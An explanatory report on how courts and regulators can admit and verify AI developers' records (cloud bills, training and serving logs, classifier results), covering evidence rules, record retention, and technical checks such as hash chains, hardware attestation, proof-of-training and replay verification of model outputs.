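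A cloud bill usually meets these conditions, since cloud companies issue bills every month and rely on them to get paid. Under Rule 902(11), someone responsible for the records can sign a certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(12) allows the same for foreign records in civil cases, and a separate statute covers foreign records in criminal ones. But *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the federal judge who chairs the committee, describes recent prosecutions that failed to prove a person's status as a member of an Indian tribe because the government relied on business-records certificates without meeting the requirements.

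Even an admissible bill may contain details the court can't rely on. In *United States v. Vigneau* (1999), a federal appeals court held that Western Union's money-transfer forms couldn't prove who had sent the money, because the senders had supplied their own names and nobody had checked them. The same objection could apply to a customer name on a cloud bill. If the cloud company checked the customer's identity or matched the name to a bank account, the bill is better evidence of who the customer was.

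### A training-run log

Software writes most lines in a training log, and the hearsay rule applies only to statements by people, so the main task is authentication. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a system's output by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. An engineer could explain how the training software records times and steps, or a qualified person could certify this under Rule 902(13). Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for a copy of a file, usually after comparing the copy's digital fingerprint with the original's.

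The hearsay rule applies to notes that staff add to the log, such as an engineer's "restarted for release candidate", because a person made the statement. A regulator can usually still use such a note against the developer, because the rules let a party offer its opponent's own statements, including those the opponent's employees made about their work.

It is harder for the developer to use the same note in its own favour. If an engineer wrote "internal prototype only" beside the job, the developer would have to show that the note falls within the business-records exception. The regulator could object that the engineer wrote it after learning of the investigation.

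Rule 803(7) is more helpful to a developer that wants to prove it never released a model. It lets a party offer the lack of an entry in a regularly kept record as evidence that an event didn't happen. If the developer invoices every paying customer and no invoice lists a charge for the model, the court can consider the missing charge. An opponent can still argue that the invoices are incomplete.

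### A classifier's result

A classifier's label is a conclusion that software draws from readings, so it is much more like an expert's opinion than a bill. If an expert relies on the label, Rule 702 requires the party offering the expert's opinion to show that it will help the court, rests on enough data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

Meeting the authentication rules isn't enough to make this kind of evidence admissible. According to the draft committee note in Furman's report, a Rule 902(13) certificate shows that evidence is authentic but doesn't ensure that it is reliable, and satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) doesn't make such evidence admissible. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines federal opinions on that rule from January 2020 to April 2026. It discusses a proposal to abolish the rule because its wording confuses authenticity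 with reliability. It also discusses a warning from the committee's reporter that abolition could cause trouble for "simple machine-generated evidence". A training log would probably count as such evidence.

In a criminal case, the prosecution may also need to call the analyst who ran the classifier. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that an expert couldn't support an opinion by repeating an absent analyst's testimonial statements to the jury. According to Furman, lower courts disagree about whether an expert can still rely on an absent analyst's report without disclosing it, and most have said no.

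| Record | Main obstacle | Usual solution | What the other side can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill | Hearsay | Business-records exception and a certificate | Who the customer was, and what the chips did |
| Training-run log | Showing that the system records events accurately | An engineer's testimony or a certificate | Missing entries, staff notes, and any later use of the model |
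| Classifier's result | Showing that the method is reliable | An expert, with error rates from similar conditions | Whether the tests resemble the chips and jobs in the case |

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if a party offers a classifier's result without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the software but doesn't know how it works. The committee proposed Rule 707 to close that gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence, and most commenters who addressed the term found it too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it included any computer printout. The rule would then have covered a cloud bill, even though adding up chip-hours doesn't require expert opinion.

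The Justice Department argued that courts didn't need a new rule because Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and the proposal addressed a speculative problem, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

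In May 2026, the committee rewrote the proposal but didn't advance it. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence", meaning machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would fit this definition because it predicts what a chip was doing, but a program that multiplies chip-hours by a price probably wouldn't.

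The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether those tests took place in conditions similar enough to those in the case, whether independent evaluators had access to the system, and whether anyone could reproduce the result. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier only on small machines, so it would be hard to show that their test conditions were similar enough to those in the fictional developer's cluster. A lawyer could also point to the errors that Kimpson found in another published classifier.

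Courts will have to rely on the existing rules for some time. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that any version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The Advisory Committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

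The committee has also drafted a rule on forgeries made with generative AI, which could apply to a fake invoice or log. Someone challenging a record would first have to present real evidence that it was fabricated. The other side would then have to show that the record was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee hasn't proposed this rule either, partly because only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported dealing with the problem.

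### The English presumption that computers work

In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless the defence raises some evidence of a fault. The prosecution then has to prove that the computer was reliable. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it was impractical.

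The Post Office scandal showed how hard it can be for a defendant to challenge computer records. From 1999, the Post Office used Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the people who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, many of them for theft or false accounting. Branch managers could see the shortfall on their screens, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the information about the system's faults.

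In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause such shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. The presumption helped cause these convictions by allowing prosecutors to rely on Horizon's figures unless a defendant could point to a fault. The Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. Without those disclosures, defendants had little chance of finding a fault.

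From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption. The law on computer records in English criminal cases may have changed since then.

An AI developer's serving log could create the same imbalance. Suppose a software fault assigns some requests to the wrong account, and a prosecutor uses the log to argue that an employee gave an outsider access. Only the developer would have the error reports that could clear the employee. The defence should ask for the gateway's error reports and change history as well as the log.

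A working computer can also produce a misleading record. Slurm, for example, prints zeros for missing measurements, so a court that presumes the computer worked still doesn't know whether a zero was measured or the measurement is missing.

British police records show that even a low error rate can do serious harm. *The other side of communications data* (Smith, 2014), a blog post with figures now running to 2025, tracks errors in data about who contacted whom and when. For some years, reportable errors have affected about 0.1% of the items authorities requested, but since 2008 such errors have led to 89 serious events, including searches of innocent people's homes, wrongful arrests and false accusations. An investigator who uses a network address to identify a model's user should look for a second record before accusing anyone.

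### How much proof each decision needs

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inadequate. Getty had to prove that Stability trained its model in the UK, so Stability didn't have to prove that it trained the model elsewhere. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. In most civil cases, a claim has to be more likely than not to be true. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt or, in England, make the jury sure of it.

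Suppose a cloud company resells the fictional developer's models. Its March bill to the Berlin insurer lists 40 million tokens under the disputed model's general name, but the developer says the model was still internal in March.

The bill easily justifies an inquiry. US courts generally enforce an agency's subpoena if the subject is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably specific and the information is relevant. The agency doesn't need to show that anyone probably broke the law.

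The same bill could be enough in a civil case. Suppose California alleges that the developer released a larger model that meets the state's size threshold without publishing a transparency report. The bill suggests that an outsider was paying to use that model. The developer might reply that the general name could have referred to an older version. If the court thinks there is a 20% chance of that, the insurer is still 80% likely to have had the disputed model, which is enough for the state to prove that fact.

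A criminal case based on the bill would probably fail. Suppose prosecutors charge a manager with knowingly lying to federal investigators by saying that no customer had access. The same 20% chance may leave a reasonable doubt about whether the statement was false. The bill also doesn't show that the manager knew about the sale. Prosecutors would need the gateway's record of the exact version, and perhaps an email telling the manager about the insurer.

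The bill has to be admissible in either American case. Under a 1987 Supreme Court decision, the party offering evidence generally has to show that it more likely than not meets the conditions for admission. The rules committee has proposed adding this standard to Rule 104(a). A judge who admits a bill has decided only that the jury can consider it.

EU courts have fewer technical rules on admitting evidence and mainly consider how reliable it is. If a provider challenged a fine from the Commission, the Commission would normally have to prove the breach. However, the provider would have to prove some points itself, such as that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk.

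### Records that no longer exist

Companies keep different records for different lengths of time. Tax and accounting rules usually make them keep invoices for years, and US export rules require records of covered transactions to be kept for five years. Providers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to keep old versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model's release.

Technical logs may last only a few weeks. Microsoft is previewing a service that gives AI agents their own identities, so that a company's records can show which agent asked for access as well as which employee runs it. Robinson (2026) reports in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* that the sign-in and audit logs expire after seven to 30 days unless the company sends them elsewhere. If a dispute begins a year later, an investigator may have the bill but not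 the logs needed to explain it.

Some companies also leave AI records out of their retention policies. According to Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026), most retention policies define records by where they are stored, such as an email server or a shared drive, and so can miss what AI tools produce.

In the United States, a company generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Suppose the fictional developer deletes each serving-log entry after 30 days, so the entry for the insurer's 5 March request would be deleted on 4 April. If a claimant threatens to sue on 20 March, the developer should stop the deletion, and it would breach its duty by losing the entry. If the first threat arrives on 20 April, the entry is already gone and the developer has probably done nothing wrong.

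Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court can do when a party loses electronic evidence:

1. The court asks whether the party should have preserved the information and failed to take reasonable steps to do so.
2. It asks whether other evidence can restore or replace the information. If the insurer still has its own record of the March requests, the court may have no reason to impose sanctions under this rule.
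3. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures that repair the harm, such as allowing evidence about the missing log.
4. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable, or even decide the whole case against that party.

Forgetting to turn off automatic deletion isn't enough to justify the harshest penalties. Deliberately destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

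### The Justice Department's memorandum

On 3 December 2026, the US Attorney General, Todd Blanche, told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and AI systems did. The account should include people's instructions, decisions and warnings, and the system's actions. The Department of Justice (2026) says the guidance applies to companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". A customer that uses the fictional developer's model could therefore face the same questions as the developer.

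The memorandum gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), they should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. They should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

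According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the memorandum states that it "creates no new legal obligations" and doesn't require any particular "recordkeeping procedure". A company therefore doesn't break the law merely by using zero data retention. Poor controls don't normally prove criminal intent, and prosecutors can give a company credit for a sensible compliance programme even if it failed to prevent the misconduct.

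Companies still have good reason to take the memorandum seriously, because it supplements the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which prosecutors use when deciding whether to charge a company and what settlement to offer. A company with no useful records may find it harder to persuade prosecutors that its controls worked, even though no rule required it to keep them.

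### Reasons to keep less

Prompts can contain medical details, trade secrets and legal advice. If a provider never stores that text, thieves can't steal it and opponents in a lawsuit can't demand it. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. Holland & Knight adds that collecting and storing large amounts of data is expensive and can intrude on people's privacy.

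A copyright case against OpenAI showed how preserving evidence can conflict with users' privacy. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the conversations as evidence. OpenAI objected that the order undermined its promises to users. The order didn't affect business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because OpenAI hadn't stored their text. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

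For disputes about deployment, a developer can often delete the conversations from the serving log and keep only the other details. Account names and network addresses can still be personal data, so the developer needs a reason to keep them and a date for deleting them. The conversations matter more when the dispute is about why an outside firm used the model, but a short report the firm wrote at the time could replace months of stored prompts.

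## How can anyone tell that the records have not been altered?

No single safeguard can show that a record is both unaltered and true. Cryptographic methods can show that nobody has changed an entry since a certain date, and some newer methods can test a log against the model itself. To check whether an entry was originally true, an investigator usually has to compare it with records somebody else made independently.

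### Ordinary errors

An investigator should rule out honest mistakes before suspecting anyone. Clocks often cause them. Suppose the Berlin insurer sends its first request at 00:30 on 1 March. A server set to universal time records it at 23:30 on 28 February, and a server set to California time records it at 15:30 on 28 February. All three times are correct, but only the Berlin time falls in March. If a clock is wrong, the investigator can often correct for it by finding an event that two systems recorded, such as a file transfer, and measuring the gap between the two recorded times.

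Shared accounts and careless labels cause other errors. If five engineers share an account, the log can't show which of them sent a request. Engineers also often start a job by copying an old script, so a training run can inherit the name "evaluation test". That mistake can matter legally, because the European Commission doesn't count evaluations towards a model's training compute. The investigator should check whether the job saved new weights, which an evaluation doesn't require.

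Bills can overstate compute use because they include reserved chips that sat idle. A discount can also lead someone to underestimate use if they divide the bill by the list price. With a 40% discount, the fictional developer's $10.5 million training run would cost $6.3 million. Dividing that by the list price of $2.50 per chip-hour gives about 2.5 million chip-hours instead of 4.2 million, or about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^24.

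Honest errors usually occur whether or not they help the company. If every wrong label in a year lowers the compute total, someone may have chosen those labels for that purpose.

### Who controls a record, and what they could gain

The risk that someone will falsify a record depends on who can change it and whether they would benefit from a false entry. The table starts with the records that need the most checking.

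| Record | Who controls it | What that party could gain from a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Training-run log and serving log | Developer | A lower compute total, a hidden customer or a more convenient date |
| Telemetry from the developer's own data centre | Developer | A disguise for what the chips were doing |
| Customer's copies of requests and answers | Customer | Usually little, unless it is suing the developer or hiding its own use |
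| Cloud bill | Cloud company | Usually little, though it may want to hide a customer that it needed an export licence to serve |
| Electricity meter readings and bank statements | Electricity supplier and bank | Almost nothing |

This ranking is only a starting point. Amazon, for example, rents chips to Anthropic but has also invested in it, so a cloud company isn't always neutral. An employee with administrator access may also have a reason to change a log, even if the company has none.

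Whether an entry helps or hurts the developer matters as much as who recorded it. The developer's serving log is poor evidence that no outsider used the model, because the developer benefits from that conclusion. If the same log lists the Berlin insurer, that entry is much better evidence that the insurer used the model, since the developer had no obvious reason to invent a customer that creates legal duties for it.

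### Chained hashes

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. In a hash chain, the software calculates each new code from the latest entry and the previous code, so every code also depends on all earlier entries.

In a simplified example, each entry is the number of requests from outside accounts in one day. The code for each entry is the last two digits of the sum of that entry and 7 times the previous code. The starting code is 0.

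| Day | Outside requests | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 12 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 March | 40 | 12 × 7 + 40 = 124 | 24 |
| 3 March | 25 | 24 × 7 + 25 = 193 | 93 |

If someone later changes the 40 to 0, the code for 2 March becomes 84. The code for 3 March then becomes 13, because 84 × 7 + 25 = 613. Anyone who kept the original final code, 93, can see that the log has changed.

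The toy rule is easy to defeat, because also changing the last entry from 25 to 5 would bring the final code back to 93. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce 256-bit codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find different entries that give the same code.

A matching code proves that the entries have not changed since the software calculated it, but not that they were true. If the software had recorded 0 requests on 2 March when there were really 40, the chain would preserve the false 0. The developer could also change an old entry and recalculate every later code, so the check works only if someone else holds one of the original codes.

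### Timestamps, locked storage and outside copies

An outside timestamp puts a code in someone else's hands:

1. Each night, the developer's software sends the day's final code to an independent timestamping service.
2. The service adds the date and time, and signs the result.
3. A year later, an investigator recalculates the chain from the log and compares the final code with the signed one.

The service receives only the code, not the log. A match proves that the log existed in its present form by the time of the signature. Someone could still have changed an entry earlier that day. The developer could also have kept two logs, timestamped both, and handed over the more convenient one. To guard against a second log, a regulator could require the developer to use one named service and ask that service for every code it had signed.

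A timestamp shows that a log has changed but can't restore the original. Write-once storage preserves the original by locking each file against changes and deletion until a set date, but someone can still write a false entry or leave one out. Some storage services also let an administrator with special permission lift the lock, so the investigator should ask who had that permission and whether they used it.

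The cloud provider can also keep a copy of the log, which the developer can't alter without the provider's help. But if the developer uploaded the log, the copy proves only what the developer uploaded. The provider's own measurements of power, traffic and reserved chips are a more useful check because they don't come from the developer's software.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation moves the signature closer to the event. The chip itself signs a statement about what it was running, before the developer's staff can edit it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how a chip could report its computation in this way:

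1. The chip generates two linked keys. The private key never leaves the chip, and the regulator receives the public key before any measurements begin.
2. Meters on the chip record its activity, such as the number of clock cycles.
3. The chip signs the measurements with its private key.
4. The regulator uses the public key to check the signature.

A valid signature on a chip's measurements proves that they came from that chip and that nobody changed them afterwards. If the chip also signs a hash of the weights it loaded, the regulator can tell which model file was on it. But if someone corrupts a meter's input, the measurement will be false and the chip's signature on it will still be valid.

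Reports can also be accurate but incomplete. If the fictional developer submits signed reports from 9,000 of its 10,000 chips, every signature will be valid and the compute total will still be 10% too low. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want a way to verify which chips were connected for a training run.

The person who wants to cheat may also own the chip. Chip makers have mostly designed these security features to protect a customer's data from other people, and owners have unlimited time to open their own hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, notes that current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. These systems also require trust in the manufacturer and how it manages its keys.

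Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. It may be enough if any tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find, because even a government would struggle to open and modify thousands of chips one by one. Ansari sees a more serious threat in a hidden weakness inserted during design or manufacture, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

Some of the necessary parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 has keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, and it checks the signature on its low-level software when it starts. According to Ansari, however, the H100's protected mode doesn't cover jobs that run across several chips. The AViD report describes current systems as generally unsuitable for training or running the largest models.

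### Testing a training record against the weights

A hash identifies a file of weights but doesn't show how the developer produced it. Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) credits it with setting out the idea of proving that a particular training process took place. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A checker picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint, and compares the result with the later one. The two rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the checker has to allow a small difference.

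Other researchers soon showed that people could forge early versions of these proofs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* with a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which is meant to show which data produced a model even if the developer is willing to spend more on cheating than it spent on training.

They keep the spot checks and add two others. The developer has to commit in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. The checker also tests whether each checkpoint has briefly memorised the text that came just before it:

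memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training passage

Suppose the fictional model's loss, or prediction error, is 2.50 on both a certain passage and unseen text at one checkpoint. At the next checkpoint, its loss is still 2.50 on unseen text but has fallen to 2.44 on the passage. Memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.06, as the checker would expect if the developer had trained on that passage between the two checkpoints. If many passages from the log show no such rise, the developer may not have trained on them.

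Choi and colleagues say their methods can use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute, which would be about 55,000 chip-hours for the fictional run. They warn that the methods aren't provably secure and would almost certainly miss a false log that differs from the truth in only a few passages. The checker also needs access to the weights and training data, which developers guard closely.

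*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer method that combines this kind of testing with a hash chain. Software records every training step as it happens. Each entry contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the step and a hash of the data. The software signs each entry and links it to the previous one. It also repeats a random sample of steps to check that they give the recorded results.

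Checking a small sample is enough to catch extensive cheating. If the software repeats 1% of steps at random, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false steps is

1 − 0.99^*k*

This gives a 63% chance of detection for 100 false steps and more than 99% for 500. The fictional run has 625,000 steps, so the sample would almost certainly expose a developer that falsified even a thousandth of them (625). It would probably miss a single false step, although the fingerprints might still reveal a change to the weights.

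Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. For the largest, which they trained on two chips, the method took up to 19% longer than ordinary training and used up to 11% more memory. If the fictional run also took 19% longer, it would need another 800,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $2 million. Nobody has shown that the increase would be the same for a model fifty times larger trained on 10,000 chips.

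The method also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the entries. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't modify or imitate this program. That may be reasonable for the research leaderboard they built, but it is a strong assumption to make about a large company whose legal obligations give it a reason to cheat.

A zero-knowledge proof could let a developer prove a statement about its weights without revealing them, and without the checker having to trust the developer's machines. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a model with secret weights reaches a claimed score on a given set of text. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the computation needed for this kind of proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But the proof concerns the finished model's performance, so it provides little evidence of when or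 where the developer trained the model.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes proving every training step as substantially harder than proving inference, because training runs are longer and involve far more computation. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proving even the largest runs is feasible, but say developers will accept only a single-digit percentage increase in cost.

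### Checking that an answer came from the declared model

In a dispute over deployment, which version of a model a customer used may matter more to an investigator than how the developer trained it. Suppose the insurer's bill lists only the model's general name, and the developer says that an older version answered in March. If the insurer kept the answers it received, an investigator with access to both versions' weights can test which version produced them.

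Asking each version the same questions again won't settle the matter, because models normally choose words partly at random. Even without that randomness, small rounding differences can change an answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, even though it always chose the most likely word.

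Their solution is to repeat the random choices as well. The software that picks each token adds random numbers to the model's scores and takes the highest total. A starting number, called a seed, determines those random numbers. The check has four steps:

1. The investigator obtains the prompt, the answer, the seed and the settings.
2. A trusted machine runs the declared model on this text and calculates which token it would have chosen at each point.
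3. The software measures how far each recorded token fell short of the model's own choice. If the two are the same, the gap is zero.
4. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on different hardware.

With the right model, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself almost perfectly after 300 tokens, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. It sometimes missed the smallest changes when the honest runs came from several types of chip. The main experiments used models with up to 30 billion parameters. They covered compression and wrong settings, but did not compare two checkpoints of the same model. An investigator should therefore first try the method on answers known for certain to come from a particular version of the model.

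Checking takes little compute because a model can read a finished answer much faster than it can write one. The insurer's 40 million tokens for March would take about 8 × 10^18 FLOP to check, or less than six chip-hours at the speed of the fictional training run. If nobody recorded the seeds, the investigator could use a simpler measure of how likely the model was to write each token. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this measure needs five to ten times as many tokens to detect some changes, but the insurer has millions of tokens.

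Other methods require different kinds of access. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for AI services, compares several of them.

| Method | What it requires | Reported performance | What it leaves open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying tokens with the same seed | Weights, settings and seed | Near-perfect detection of a compressed model within 300 tokens | Who asked, and when | Karvonen and colleagues |
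| Comparing fingerprints of the model's internal calculations | Weights, and extra records from the provider | Near-perfect detection of a compressed model within 2 tokens | Whether the model wrote the text | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Comparing samples of answers statistically | Reference weights and about ten answers per prompt | Median detection rate of 77.4% | Whether the bill is right | *From Models to Services* |
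| Checking hidden tokens on a bill | The provider's cooperation | Detection rates of up to 94.7% | Which customer used the tokens | *From Models to Services* |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | A provider willing to compute the proof | Under 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion parameters | Who asked, and when | *From Models to Services* |

Fingerprints of a model's internal calculations need very little text, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that they confirm only that the text is consistent with those calculations. Someone could write an answer by hand, run it through the model and record genuine fingerprints.

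All of the replay methods also have to distinguish harmless rounding errors from the substitution of another model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares each run with an idealised one that has no rounding errors. Rounding should cause small, predictable differences between the two, whereas a substituted model should cause much larger ones.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this uncertainty but can take far longer to compute. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 23 days of preparation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes newer systems that prove a whole answer at once instead of repeating the work for every token. *VeriLLM* (2025), which relies on other machines to repeat the calculation, reports an average overhead of 0.78% of inference time for a 7-billion-parameter model.

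A perfect match connects the insurer's text to certain weights, but it doesn't show when the text was produced. Someone with access to the model could have produced the same text in June. To prove that the insurer received it in March, the investigator would want a timestamped copy or a matching entry in the serving log.

### What works now and what needs new hardware

Hash chains, outside timestamps and locked storage work on ordinary computers, so a regulator could ask developers to use them today. Replaying answers is also practical if the investigator can get the weights. Karvonen and colleagues have released software for this that works with vLLM, a common program for running models.

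Ansari's April 2026 review rates billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspections as ready for use. It classes attestation built on existing commercial chips as near-term. Attestation that could withstand a determined government, meters that count operations on the chip, and proofs of training still need research.

Liu and Sharma published their method a few months after that review, so a working prototype of proofs of training now exists for small models. Ansari's rating still seems right for the largest models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) had already listed proof of learning and the verification of computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems.

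New chip designs are the slowest option. O'Gara and colleagues expect them to take several years to reach production, and manufacturers to keep selling chips without the new features in the meantime. The researchers therefore favour methods that operators can add to existing chips.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes attaching devices to a data centre's network cables to copy or hash the traffic. Inspectors would later pick random samples and repeat the computation on several types of trusted machine, so that they wouldn't have to rely on a single manufacturer. They could then link each piece of work to the hardware that performed it and the time it ran. This wouldn't require new AI chips, but somebody would have to install the devices and check that no cable bypassed them.

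### When several records agree

Until such systems exist, the best protection against a false record is usually another record from a different source. The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence a second record can add.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that the Berlin insurer used the model in March. The insurer appears in both the developer's serving log and a bill. Assume that it would appear in each record 80% of the time if it had used the model, and 4% of the time if it hadn't. Each record then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.04 = 20, so the log alone raises the probability from 10% to 69%.

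If the two records are independent, the investigator can multiply their ratios:

20 × 20 = 400

Together, the serving log and the bill raise the probability to about 98%. But if the billing software produces the bill by adding up entries in the log, any false entry in the log will also appear on the bill. The bill then adds no evidence once the investigator has seen the log, so the combined likelihood ratio is still 20 and the probability is still 69%.

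Records are often only partly independent. The log and the bill may come from different programs that look up customers' names in the same database. Suppose that when the log wrongly names the insurer, the bill repeats the error half the time. The chance that both are wrong is then 0.04 × 0.5 = 2%, instead of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. If nothing else changes, the combined ratio falls from 400 to 0.64 / 0.02 = 32 and the probability falls to 78%, so the shared database removes most of the benefit of the second record.

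| Relationship between the log and the bill | Combined ratio | Probability that the insurer used the model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 400 | 98% |
| The bill repeats half of the log's false entries | 32 | 78% |
| The software calculates the bill from the log | 20 | 69% |

A power record can help because it starts with a physical measurement. Rahman and Tajdari checked the sensors in one of their computers by comparing the power that the chip reported with readings from a smart plug at the wall, across 49 workloads. In a data centre, an investigator could compare the chips' reported power with the electricity supplier's meter. If the developer's telemetry showed most chips idle while the meter showed the building near full load, the mismatch would need an explanation.

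Records also have to agree about the same fact to corroborate each other. Suppose a cloud bill, a power record and a serving log all show that 500 chips were busy in March. If the cloud company, the electricity supplier and the developer each made their own measurements, this is strong evidence that the chips were running. But the power record doesn't identify the customer, so it shouldn't make the investigator any more confident that the customer was the insurer.

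The investigator can test whether records are independent by tracing each figure back to the person or device that first recorded it. If the bill and the log misspell the insurer's name the same way, or lack the same hour of data, they probably have a common source. Separate measurements normally differ a little, so a power meter and a chip sensor that agree to the last digit deserve a closer look.
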